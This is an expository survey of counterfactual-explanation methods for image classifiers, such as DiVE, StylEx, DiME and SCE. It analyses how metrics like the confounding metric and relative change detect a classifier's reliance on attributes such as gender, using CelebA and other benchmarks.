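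Extrapolation is most useful when the classifier relies less on group. If smile and group agree in only 70% of the training data, the group feature has a weight of 0.37. The path crosses the boundary at about (0.2, −0.6), where the face still looks like a woman's. An auditor who stopped there might conclude that the classifier does not use gender. If λ keeps growing, the group feature changes sign when the mouth feature reaches about 1.7, well within the normal range for a smile. At 50% agreement the weight is 0, and the group feature stays at −1 however far the path goes.

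The size of the change also depends on the autoencoder. Suppose that in another autoencoder one unit of the second coordinate changes the group feature by 2 instead of 1. The gradient along that coordinate doubles, so the coordinate moves twice as far, and each unit of movement has twice the effect on the face. The group feature therefore changes four times as much. At 70% agreement, it changes by 1.47 for every 1 that the mouth changes. The classifier's reliance on gender now looks four times as strong, even though the classifier is the same. The sequence of images can show that the classifier responds to a feature, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the classifier responds.

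A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so the direction that matters at the original image may matter less further along a straight path. A large λ can also move the coordinates into regions that the generator's training data didn't cover, where an attribute may change in the image even though the classifier doesn't rely on it.

### Choosing the score in advance

In Progressive Exaggeration, the method behind the opening example of the smiling woman who became a man, the desired score is an input to the generator. Singla and colleagues divide the range of scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins. To change the score of an image x by δ, the program finds the bin c that contains f(x) + δ and draws

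x′ = G(E(x), c)

The user can raise or lower δ and watch the face change across the range.

The researchers train the encoder and generator to meet three requirements. First, the new images should look realistic. As in the GAN that Denton and colleagues used, the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which here sees each image together with its bin. Second, the classifier's score for the new image should be close to f(x) + δ. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, enforces this. Third, changing the score by δ and then by −δ should restore the original image, as should setting δ to 0. The penalty for this requirement is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

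Reversibility makes the generator less likely to replace the person with someone else who has the right score. But none of the requirements limits how many attributes may change. The generator can turn a woman into a man while adding a smile and still meet all three, as long as the pictures look real, the scores are right and the reverse step restores the original woman.

After training, each picture takes one pass through the two networks, with no search. But each new classifier needs its own generator, which must be trained first. The discriminator also compares each generated face with real faces from the same bin, so the generator may copy features that are common in that bin even if they don't affect the classifier's output.

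### Explanations that only change the smile

A smile classifier will change its answer if the person smiles more broadly. This explanation is correct but doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier relies on gender. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such explanations trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, because they only strengthen or weaken the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. A search for the smallest change tends to find them first, since the smile affects a reasonably good smile classifier's score more than anything else does.

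Their method, DiVE, looks for several explanations of the same image at once. Each one is a list of changes εᵢ to the latent coordinates, and together they minimise

Σ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ·Σ L_prox(εᵢ) + α·L_div(ε₁, …, εₙ)

The first term is small if the classifier gives the desired score. The second adds the pixel differences from the original image to the sizes of the changes in the latent coordinates, which favours explanations that change only a few coordinates. The third is large if the lists of changes resemble each other. Without further restrictions, the explanations can still be several versions of the same smile, because more than one coordinate may affect the mouth.

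Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measure how much each coordinate influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[∇ ln p(y|z) · ∇ ln p(y|z)ᵀ]

Here p(y|z) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for the image G(z), and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. A diagonal entry is large if a small change in its coordinate has a large effect on the probability. The off-diagonal entries show which coordinates affect the probability together. DiVE uses these entries to group the coordinates, and each explanation may change only the coordinates in its own group. If one group contains everything to do with smiling, the explanations for the other groups must change the label without changing the smile.

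The method assumes that the most influential coordinates usually belong to the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. In the two-feature example, with a logistic function turning the score into a probability, the diagonal entries are proportional to the squared weights. At 70% agreement they are 1 for the mouth and 0.13 for the group, so blocking the mouth forces the search to use the group feature and exposes the reliance on gender. At 90% agreement they are 1 and 1.72, so blocking the most influential coordinate, now the group feature, would hide the reliance on gender and leave only the mouth. An auditor who uses DiVE should therefore look at the explanations from every group of coordinates, including the most influential one.

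Forcing the label to flip can also require an unrealistic change. At 70% agreement, if only the group feature is changed, it must reach 2.7 to flip the unsmiling woman's label. Men average 1 on this feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so hardly any man has a value that high.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the methods on a classifier for the CelebA label "Young". They counted an explanation as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but not that of a separate attribute detector.

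| Method | Attributes changed, on average | Non-trivial explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.12% |
| xGEMs with a newer network | 6.92 | 18.56% |
| xGEMs with DiVE's disentangled autoencoder | 6.70 | 34.62% |
| DiVE without blocking | 4.81 | 43.51% |
| DiVE, coordinates grouped by influence | 4.82 | 42.99% |
| DiVE, coordinates grouped by joint influence | 4.58 | 51.07% |

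The full method reached 51%, against 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, but blocking accounts for only a small part of this difference. DiVE reached 44% without blocking, and the simpler form of blocking did not help. The autoencoder matters more, since giving it to xGEMs raised that method's rate by 16 percentage points. It is trained to be disentangled, so each latent coordinate should control a separate feature of the image.

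The low figure for Progressive Exaggeration is unsurprising because its training rewards faces that look like real faces with the desired score, and most faces that a good classifier labels as old look old.

A non-trivial explanation in this sense is one that makes the classifier wrong, at least according to the detector. The cause could be a change in skin colour, but it could also be a change in lighting or in a pattern people can't interpret. So the 51% does not measure how often DiVE found reliance on a protected attribute. The figure also depends on the classifier, because one that responded only to signs of age would have few non-trivial explanations.

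DiVE also often failed to flip the label. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) reran it on a smile classifier in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, and it changed the label for only 44.6% of the images. Allowing 100 optimisation steps raised this to 92.0%.

An advantage of DiVE is that its autoencoder and the classifier it explains can learn from different data. Rodríguez and colleagues showed this with small pictures of letters, in which they had planted a correlation between letter and font. They trained the autoencoder on some letters and the classifier on others, and still found counterfactuals that fooled the classifier without changing the letter.

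### Training the generator with the classifier

A generator trained without the classifier may leave out details the classifier depends on. *Explaining in Style* (2021), from a team at Google, gives the example of retinal photographs. A generator can produce realistic ones without reproducing the small signs of a particular disease, and it then can't be used to explain a classifier for that disease.

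The team's method, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, a generator whose internal "style" coordinates often control single visual features, such as the shape of the eyes. During training the generator receives the encoder's description of an image together with the classifier's output C(x), and it has to redraw the image. The loss has four parts:

L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The first two are the usual losses for training StyleGAN2. The third penalises differences between the original x and the redrawn image x′. The fourth is the KL divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which is large if the classifier gives the two images different scores. This term therefore penalises a redrawn face that looks right but has lost something the classifier uses.

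A second procedure, AttFind, then searches for the style coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. To find what makes a "perceived age" classifier label a face young, it starts with images that the classifier labels old. It changes each coordinate of each image in both directions, records the change in the score for "young", and averages the changes over all the images. It ignores any coordinate that raises the score on average in both directions, and adds the remaining coordinate with the largest effect to a list. AttFind then removes every image for which this coordinate alone had a large effect and repeats the process with the rest, until no images are left or the list is long enough.

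The result is a ranked list of unnamed changes. A person has to look at the pictures to decide what each coordinate does, such as adding glasses or lightening the skin. Each entry is in effect an attribute counterfactual for an attribute that the program found on its own. Seeing the changes separately makes them easier to interpret than a face in which everything changes at once. For a single image, StylEx can either show the coordinates with the largest separate effects or add changes one at a time until the label flips.

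Removing the explained images keeps the list short, but it can hide a weaker reliance. Suppose a smile coordinate has a large effect on every image and a gender coordinate has a moderate effect on the same images. AttFind would list the smile coordinate, remove all the images and stop. To check for gender, an auditor would have to look at the effects of the unlisted coordinates.

### Diffusion models

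A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program mixes a clean image x with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, α_t falls and more of the image disappears. The model learns to go back one step at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a new image. Jeanneret and colleagues use such a model in their method, DiME. They add only a moderate amount of noise to a photograph, 60 steps out of 200, so that its coarse structure survives. Then they remove the noise again while steering each step towards the desired label. The model normally draws the next image at random around a mean μ with covariance Σ. DiME shifts the mean to

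μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t)·∇L

where L combines the classifier's error on the desired label with a measure of how different the image looks from the original.

This gradient is hard to compute because the classifier was trained on clean photographs, and its response to a face covered in noise is a poor guide to how it treats faces. Earlier work on guided diffusion solved this by training another classifier on noisy images, but an auditor needs to explain the existing one. At every step, DiME therefore uses the diffusion model to remove the remaining noise, runs the classifier on the resulting clean image and computes the gradient there. Tracing this gradient back through all the denoising steps would take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead use the noise formula above, in which a small change in z_t corresponds to a change 1/√α_t times as large in the clean image. They divide the gradient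 by √α_t and apply it to the noisy image.

DiME flipped the label of 97.9% of the faces when it used gradients from clean images, but only 19.7% when it used gradients from the noisy images. That is not far above the 8.6% that flipped when the model added and removed noise without steering. Using the gradient at the original photograph throughout flipped 70.0%. That gradient is free of noise but doesn't account for the changes already made.

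This denoising is slow because the first of the 60 steps requires 60 runs of the diffusion model, the second requires 59, and so on, for a total of 1,830 runs per counterfactual. The paper reports about 1,800.

DiME's pictures are much more realistic than those of earlier methods. On FID, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ statistically (lower is better), DiME scored 3.17 for smile counterfactuals and DiVE scored 29.4. DiME does better partly because it keeps much of the original photograph, while DiVE has to rebuild the whole face from a short list of coordinates. But in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a poor picture that correctly reveals what the classifier uses is more valuable as an explanation than a good one that does not.

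Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, made the procedure faster. At each step the diffusion model already estimates the noise in the image. Their method, FastDiME, subtracts this estimate to get an approximate clean image immediately:

x̄ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

Here ε̂ is the estimated noise. The result is an average of the clean images that denoising could produce. The method uses the classifier's gradient at this average instead of the gradient at a fully denoised image, so the number of model runs grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. Weng and colleagues report that the method is 20 times as fast as comparable ones.

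FastDiME also limits where the image may change. After some initial steps, it compares the approximate clean image with the original, marks the region where they differ and restores everything outside it. An earlier method, ACE, restored the unchanged parts only at the end, when doing so could change the label back. Weng and colleagues mainly wanted to change small objects, such as the pacemaker in a chest X-ray. They produce an attribute counterfactual by steering the image with a pacemaker classifier, then check whether the diagnostic classifier under study changes its diagnosis.

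### Sparse and diverse counterfactuals

The smallest change that flips a label is not always the most informative. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "not smiling", a faint mixture of unrelated changes can flip the label. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues prefer a counterfactual that clearly changes one feature, followed by a second that changes a different one. Their method, SCE, adds three things to a search with a diffusion model.

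A classifier's score can rise and fall sharply between nearly identical images, and a search can get stuck in these irregularities or exploit them. SCE therefore trains a second network that imitates the classifier but whose score varies more gradually, and follows that network's gradients. It still checks the resulting image against the original classifier. To make changes sparse, SCE restores unaffected parts of the picture after every step. Finally, it locks whatever an earlier counterfactual changed, so that the next one has to change something else.

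The researchers compared SCE with three other methods on a CelebA classifier for blond hair. They also trained a second copy of the classifier from different random starting weights and measured how many of the successful counterfactuals changed its prediction too. A counterfactual that changes only the original classifier's prediction probably depends on chance features of that classifier's weights.

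| Method | Labels flipped | Flips that also work on the copy | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 51.9 | 72.3 |
| SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 75.5 | 79.3 |
| FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 46.6 | 75.8 |

The last two columns use an attribute detector with 40 outputs. Sparsity is high if one output changes much more than the rest, and diversity is high if two counterfactuals for the same face change different outputs. DiME flipped as many labels as SCE, but more than a third of its flips failed on the copy. The results were closer on smiles, where SCE flipped 81% of the labels, fewer than the others, and ACE did slightly better on the copy.

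The researchers tested what each component contributes by removing one at a time and running the method on artificial images. The label was the brightness of a small square, which correlated with the background's brightness in the training data. Removing smoothing cut the share of flipped labels from 100% to 2%, and removing the locks cut diversity from 95.5 to 7.4.

SCE found that it could change the blond-hair classifier's label either by changing the hair colour or by altering features associated with men or women. The second change suggests that the classifier relies on gender as well as hair. SCE found it without being told to look for gender, and a method that stopped after one counterfactual per face might have shown only the hair change. However, SCE locks regions of the picture, and the next counterfactual cannot use a locked region. Hair and mouth occupy different regions, but gender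 and age both affect most of the face, so locking a region after changing one may prevent the next counterfactual from showing the other.

### Editing the representations of a foundation model

Many image classifiers build on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit these numbers, called z, directly. For faces, they use OpenAI's CLIP model unchanged. They train a diffusion model to turn z back into a picture, with a separate code that preserves what z leaves out, such as the pose.

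Their method, DiDAE, needs a dictionary of directions in the representation, ideally one for each recognisable feature. An edit moves the representation along one direction v:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)·v

The number c is how much of the feature the picture has now, and c′ is how much it should have. The program fits a linear copy of the classifier to the representations to find which direction of change raises the score for the other label. It doesn't need to search or compute a gradient.

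How far to move is the same question as how to choose λ in Latent Shift. In an earlier version, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, chose the step that exactly reverses the linear copy's score. If w holds the copy's weights, the step is

δ = −2·(wᵀz)/(wᵀv) · v

The denominator is small when the classifier barely uses the feature, so weak reliance leads to a very large step. In the two-feature example with 70% agreement, the group feature alone would have to move from −1 to about 6.5 to reverse the unsmiling woman's score. The later version moves c only as far as the highest or lowest value found in a set of real pictures, and reports no flip if the label does not change within this range. The limit applies to one feature at a time, so an edit can still produce an unusual combination, such as a beard on a small child.

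The researchers tested DiDAE on a blond-hair classifier trained on images in which a planted correlation between hair colour and gender held 98% of the time. On one graphics processor, DiDAE produced 14.3 counterfactuals per second and SCE about 0.02. At these rates, 10,000 faces would take DiDAE about 12 minutes and SCE almost six days. But only 58.9% of DiDAE's attempts flipped the label on both the classifier and a copy of it, compared with 96.5% of SCE's. DiDAE scored higher than SCE on diversity (71.8 against 22.8) and sparsity (61.1 against 29.5).

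For faces, DiDAE's dictionary was built from CelebA's attribute labels, which identified the features to keep apart, while SCE had no such help. Diversity scores are also hard to compare between papers, because SCE's score of 75.5 in the 2025 test was for a classifier without the planted correlation. The same research group developed both methods and ran both tests.

Bender and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the check against a copy. SCE often flipped the label by painting masks and textures that didn't look like parts of a real face, and these images pass the check if the copy responds to the same patterns as the original. They therefore give more weight to whether retraining a classifier with the counterfactuals improves it, and DiDAE did better on blond hair by that measure.

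The method can also search an unlabelled dictionary. In one test, the researchers planted a correlation between fireboats and jets of water, then used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions to study a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They first counted how often an edit flipped the linear copy. They then generated the edited images and counted how often an edit both flipped the real classifier and changed the intended feature. The count fell from 444 to 92 for the water jet, and from 309 to 4 for a direction that an automatic naming tool had called "hertfordshire". An auditor using only the linear copy would have ranked this direction almost as high as the water jet, the real shortcut.

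Faces are easier to edit than such scenes. For a related pair of classes, freight cars and passenger cars, many edits rearranged the whole picture when they should have changed only the railway tracks. A person looking at such an edit can't tell which change flipped the label.

### Access to the classifier and its data

A company that offers its classifier over the internet usually returns only an answer or a score, and an outside auditor cannot compute gradients from that. The auditor therefore cannot use most of the methods unless the company cooperates.

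| Method | Needed from the classifier | Images for the generator | Attribute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGEMs, Latent Shift | Gradients | Unlabelled, used once for all classifiers | No |
| Progressive Exaggeration | Scores and gradients | The classifier's training images, with a new generator for each classifier | No |
| DiVE | Gradients | Unlabelled, possibly from another source | No |
| StylEx | Scores and gradients for training, scores for the ranking | Unlabelled, with a new generator for each classifier | No |
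| DiME, FastDiME | Gradients | Unlabelled, used once for all classifiers | No |
| SCE | Scores, with gradients from the surrogate | Unlabelled, used once for all classifiers | No |
| DiDAE | Scores | Unlabelled, used once for all classifiers | For the dictionary used on faces |

SCE and DiDAE avoid the problem by fitting a copy to the classifier's scores. An auditor could also use a copy with the other methods, following its gradients to generate the images and then testing them on the real classifier. If the real classifier's prediction also changes, the counterfactual is valid regardless of how it was found. If it does not, the copy may have been inaccurate, so the failure is not evidence that the classifier does not rely on the attribute.

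The last column covers only generating the counterfactuals. If the auditor uses an attribute detector to count the changes, that detector must still be trained on labelled faces.

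## Comparing the changes with correlations in the training data

If a counterfactual adds a smile to a woman's face but also makes her look like a man, that is a reason to suspect the classifier relies on gender. A single example doesn't show how often this happens or whether the training data explain it. Researchers therefore generate counterfactuals for many faces, use an attribute detector to record what changed in each, and compare the totals with the correlations among the training labels. They can make this comparison in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier.

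### How often gender changes

Joshi and colleagues introduced the confounding metric in 2018, together with xGEMs. It is the share of label counterfactuals in which the person's gender differs from the original:

(1/N) · Σ 1[g(x′ᵢ) ≠ aᵢ]

Here N is the number of counterfactuals, aᵢ is the gender label of the i-th person, and g is the detector. The bracket equals 1 if the label and the detector's output differ and 0 if they match. If 100 unsmiling faces are edited to smile and the detector assigns 30 of them a gender different from their label, the metric is 0.30. Joshi and colleagues call a classifier confounded when the metric exceeds a threshold, which they do not specify.

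They do require the detector to be accurate and to have the same error rates for both values of the label. If a detector often mistook blond men for women, turning a man's hair blond would look like a change of gender. Their gender detector had a false negative rate of 0.2% for people with black hair and 1.8% for people with blond hair, so they made it worse on black hair until the rates matched.

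The two-feature rule with 90% agreement illustrates what value an auditor should expect from a biased classifier. If men and women smile equally often in the test set, and we move every face the rule classifies as unsmiling to the nearest point on the boundary, the metric is only about 0.32. It is this low because men already have the gender that the rule associates with smiling, and many women reach the boundary before the group feature changes sign. At 70% agreement, the typical unsmiling woman still counts as a woman when she reaches the boundary, so the metric does not capture the rule's reliance on gender in her case.

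### The test with smiling and gender

In the experiment behind the opening example, Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on photographs in which smiling and gender were unrelated, and compared it with the biased classifier using the confounding metric. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the test with DiVE and with xGEM+, a version of xGEMs that uses DiVE's network architecture. The table shows how often gender changed.

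| Classifier and direction of change | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | "Ground truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, towards "smiling" | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, towards "not smiling" | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, towards "smiling" | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, towards "not smiling" | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier, so all three detected the planted correlation. Among faces that gained a smile, Progressive Exaggeration changed gender in 12% for the biased classifier and 7% for the unbiased one, which had no reason to use gender. This difference of 5 percentage points is smaller than the 16 for xGEM+ and 12 for DiVE. Progressive Exaggeration did much better on faces that lost a smile, with a difference of 27 points.

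The last column measures something different, although it makes all the methods look poor. Singla and colleagues treated a higher figure for the biased classifier as better. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a classifier may have learned only part of the planted correlation, in which case a very high figure would exaggerate its bias. They therefore estimated the classifier's bias separately, using the gap between its accuracy on men and on women. This gap is a reasonable sign of bias, but it isn't the share of counterfactuals in which gender should change.

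The two quantities differ even when we know exactly how a classifier works. The two-feature rule's rates of missed smiles differ by nearly 60 percentage points between men and women, but the correct value of its confounding metric is about 32%. By the table's standard, a method that reported this correct value would seem to miss almost half of the bias. The 12%, 29% and 22% may well be too low, but we can't tell by how much from their distance from 75%.

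It is also somewhat unclear which faces the table includes. Rodríguez and colleagues report that 94% of xGEM+'s smiling counterfactuals for the biased classifier looked male. If gender changed in 29% of them, at least 65% of the original faces must have been men's. Yet a classifier that associates smiling with men should mostly classify women as not smiling, so most of the faces altered to add a smile should have been women's.

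People found the bias hard to see. Singla and colleagues showed crowd workers series of pictures and asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. For the biased classifier, the workers chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time. The researchers report an accuracy of 93.75% on this task, but they counted "smile" as the right answer for both classifiers, so workers who overlooked the gender change raised the score. The researchers suggest that the change was too gradual to notice and that it is much clearer next to the same person's pictures for the unbiased classifier, but an auditor usually has no unbiased classifier to compare with.

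### The test with hair colour and gender

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, give figures for the two hair-colour classifiers from the xGEMs experiment. Gender changed in 43.2% of the counterfactuals for the classifier with the planted correlation and in 17.0% for the one trained on ordinary CelebA data. (An appendix swaps the descriptions of the two classifiers. The main text fits better with their accuracies on ordinary photographs, 91.6% and 99.3%.)

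The 2018 paper on xGEMs breaks the same figures down by the person's original gender and hair colour:

| Person before the change | Classifier trained on ordinary data | Classifier trained on the planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Man with black hair | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Woman with black hair | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Man with blond hair | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Woman with blond hair | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| Everyone | 17.0% | 43.2% |

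These figures are better evidence than the totals because they show the direction of the changes. If a classifier associates blond hair with women, giving a black-haired man blond hair should tend to make him look like a woman, while a black-haired woman's apparent gender need not change. The figures show this pattern. The planted correlation also raised the figure for blond women tenfold, because the counterfactuals now had to turn them into dark-haired men.

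The classifier trained on ordinary data is also biased. Its counterfactual explanations turned almost half of the black-haired men into women. Most blond people in CelebA are women, and the figures in the table imply that women made up about 94% of the blond people in this test. The comparison is therefore between a classifier trained on a complete correlation between hair color and gender and one trained on a strong correlation.

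The totals also depend on the share of each group in the test set. If the four groups had been equally large, the metric for the planted correlation would have been 36% instead of 43%, with the same classifier and counterfactuals. An auditor comparing two classifiers should use the same faces for both, as Joshi and colleagues did, and report the results for each group separately.

Counting gender changes can also miss other shortcuts. In some pictures, the classifier trained on the planted correlation changed its answer after the background had changed more than the hair. The confounding metric doesn't measure background changes unless someone trains a detector for them.

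### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues think such tests are too extreme to show how a method performs on real data. In the smile test, two attributes are perfectly correlated, and the researchers assume the other attributes are unrelated. In CelebA, many attributes are correlated to varying degrees.

They also criticise a common measure of quality, the average number of attributes that change in a counterfactual. Researchers usually prefer a low number, so a method that edits only the smile scores better than one that also reveals every other feature the classifier uses, even though the second is more useful to an auditor.

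Their alternative, Correlation Difference, compares two sets of correlations. Let q be the label under study, such as "smiling", and a any other attribute. The first correlation, c(q, a), comes from the labels in the training data. For the second, an attribute detector O reads each face before and after the change:

δₐ(x) = Oₐ(x′) − Oₐ(x)

The result is 1 if the face gained the attribute, −1 if it lost it and 0 if nothing changed. The correlation between δ_q and δₐ over all successful counterfactuals is c′(q, a). The measure adds up the differences:

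CD = Σₐ |c(q, a) − c′(q, a)|

In a hypothetical set of ten faces, five gain a smile and five lose one. One person who gains a smile changes from a woman to a man, one who loses a smile changes from a man to a woman, and the other eight keep their gender. The correlation between the smile changes and the gender changes is 0.45. If smiling and being male have a correlation of 0.8 in the training labels, gender contributes |0.8 − 0.45| = 0.35 to the sum. If all ten people had changed gender in the same pattern, the correlation would be 1 and the contribution would be |0.8 − 1| = 0.2.

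On CelebA's validation images, DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, where lower is better. Averaged over the 39 other attributes, both methods are off by about 0.06 per attribute. The gap was larger in the count of changed attributes, which was 3.72 for DiME and 4.63 for DiVE on smiles. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that this count exaggerated DiME's advantage.

However, Correlation Difference is seriously flawed as a test of explanations because it uses the correlations in the labels as the right answer, whereas an explanation should show what the classifier uses. Suppose that smiling and gender have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data but the classifier uses only the mouth. A faithful method would leave gender unchanged, which would add 0.8 to its score. A generator that changed gender whenever it changed a smile, regardless of the classifier, would get a better score. A low score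 therefore shows that the changes match the dataset's correlations, which is evidence of a good explanation only if the classifier has learned those correlations.

The measure also ignores how common a change is. In the example with ten faces, gender changed in only a fifth of them and the correlation was still 0.45. If gender changed in 4% of the faces, always in the direction of the smile, the correlation would be 0.2.

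*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a variant with the same name. It takes the detector's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs, computes differences between pairs of people, and compares their correlations before and after the change. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Relative change

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, compare two classifiers' responses to the same counterfactual. They make the counterfactual with Latent Shift, which lowers the score of the classifier under study, f. Then they give the original and the changed image to a second classifier, h, which acts as the attribute detector. Relative change is the ratio of the two responses:

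(h(x′) − h(x)) / (f(x′) − f(x))

Suppose the smile score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second classifier's score for "male" falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The relative change is −0.3/−0.6 = 0.5. The confounding metric would not count this change, because the second classifier still outputs "male". A relative change of 0 means the second classifier's score did not change, and a negative value means it rose as the smile score fell.

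Cohen and colleagues first tried ordinary correlation between the two classifiers' scores, but it sometimes gave false alarms when the second score had barely moved. Relative change avoids this because it accounts for the size of the response. However, the ratio can become unstable if the first score barely moves, since that makes the denominator small. This may happen because the program enlarges the change until the first score has dropped by 0.6 or begins to rise again, and it may begin to rise after only a small drop.

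The method was tested on a classifier with a known fault, made by adding 0.3 times the score of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to the score of a smile classifier. It detected the fault on the photograph shown, where the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the modified one.

However, the 0.97 doesn't measure how large the fault was. The modified score gave eyebrows a weight of 0.3 and the smile a weight of 1, but the eyebrow score fell by 0.97 for every 1 that the modified score fell. The smile score must then have fallen by 1 − 0.3 × 0.97, or about 0.71, which is less than the eyebrow score fell. The reason may be the same as in the earlier example of Latent Shift with two autoencoders, where a feature that the latent coordinates control more strongly changed more.

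*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) describes a related score for images of sick and healthy patients. The score is high when a detector trained to recognise the suspected shortcut gives different outputs for the original image and the counterfactual. If making a patient look healthy mainly alters the shortcut, the disease classifier probably depended on that shortcut.

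### Correlation without use, and use without correlation

Cohen and colleagues computed the average relative change between pairs of CelebA classifiers, with 400 images per class. They compared these averages with the correlations between the classifiers' predictions and the correlations between the training labels. Many relationships appeared in all three. For example, lowering the smile score also lowered the scores for a slightly open mouth and high cheekbones.

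The relative change between "male" and "big nose" was small, although the two correlated strongly in both the labels and the predictions. It was large between "pointy nose" and "smiling", which hardly correlated in either. So a correlation in the training data is neither sufficient nor necessary for a classifier to use an attribute, and an auditor has to distinguish four situations, depending on whether the correlation exists and whether the classifier uses the attribute.

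| | The classifier uses the attribute | The classifier does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute correlates with the label | Gender and hair colour in the planted test. The classifier may have learned the dependence from this correlation. | "Male" and "big nose". An audit of the labels alone would raise a false alarm. |
| The attribute does not correlate with the label | "Pointy nose" and "smiling". An audit of the labels alone would give no warning. | No sign of reliance in the images tested. |

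A classifier can ignore a correlated attribute because another feature predicts the label better. In the two-feature example, the mouth measurement was noisy, so the group feature added useful information. If the noise in the mouth measurement had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the weight of the group feature would drop from 1.31 to 0.013, even though smile and group still agreed in 90% of the training data. Something similar may be true of noses, which are easy to see in a photograph.

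A classifier that uses only the nose will still predict "big nose" more often for men if men are more often labeled that way. The correlation between predictions therefore can't show whether the classifier uses gender. Balancing the training data would not remove a dependence on gender in this case, because the classifier has none. The labels themselves may apply different standards to men and women, but counterfactuals of the classifier cannot show whether they do.

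A classifier can also use a group feature when group and label are uncorrelated in the training data, as a small change to the two-feature example shows. Suppose smile and group are unrelated, but men's mouths look more smiling to the measuring program than women's. The mouth measurement is now Y + A plus noise, and the group feature is the same as before. The best linear rule gives the mouth a weight of 1 and the group feature a weight of −0.8, using the group feature to correct the mouth measurement. Switching a face from woman to man raises the score by 0.4 under this rule, compared with 2 under a rule that uses only the mouth. An auditor would be right to report that the rule uses the group feature, but removing the feature would make the rule treat men and women less equally.

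The link between pointy noses and smiles need not come from a correlation in the training data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced the link. But their classifiers differ only in their last layer, so they share most of their internal features, and the autoencoder may also change noses and mouths together. The link also varies between people. In two photographs that the classifier labelled "pointy nose", lowering that score lowered the "smiling" score in only one.

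Relative change also depends on which classifier's score is lowered. To test whether a "big nose" classifier relies on gender, one has to lower the "big nose" score and measure the change in the "male" score. Lowering the "male" score instead tests whether a gender classifier relies on noses, which are not a protected attribute.

If an attribute correlates with the label in the training data and affects the classifier, the correlation is the likely cause of the classifier's reliance on that attribute. Confirming this requires retraining the classifier on altered data.

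### Relative change before and after robust training

Several training methods are meant to stop a classifier from using such shortcuts. GroupDRO divides the training examples into groups, such as blond men and blond women, and minimises the error on the group with the worst results. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. FLAC uses a separate network that recognises the protected attribute, and trains the classifier to represent people with the same label but different attributes more similarly, and people with the same attribute but different labels less similarly.

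Cohen and colleagues measured relative change in classifiers trained with each method. The bird classifiers distinguish waterbirds from land birds in pictures where the type of bird correlates with a background of water or land. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. For this part, the researchers chose examples that go against the correlation, such as blond men.

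| Classifier | Training | Second classifier | Relative change | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Ordinary | Water | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird | GroupDRO | Water | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Waterbird | JTT | Water | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | Ordinary | Male | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| Blond hair | GroupDRO | Male | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair | FLAC at strength 0 | Male | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| Blond hair | FLAC at strength 30,000 | Male | −0.039 | 0.93 |
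| Blond hair | FLAC at strength 60,000 | Male | −0.051 | 0.92 |

Each method has its own ordinary baseline on CelebA, so the GroupDRO and FLAC rows cannot be compared with each other.

On the bird pictures, relative change and AUC agree. GroupDRO reduced the dependence on the background and improved the results on difficult examples, while JTT made both worse. The land classifier's figures follow the same pattern, with −0.36 for ordinary training, −0.22 for GroupDRO and −0.43 for JTT. This supports the measure, but the comparison covers only three models. The researchers could not test JTT on blond hair because its code ran out of memory.

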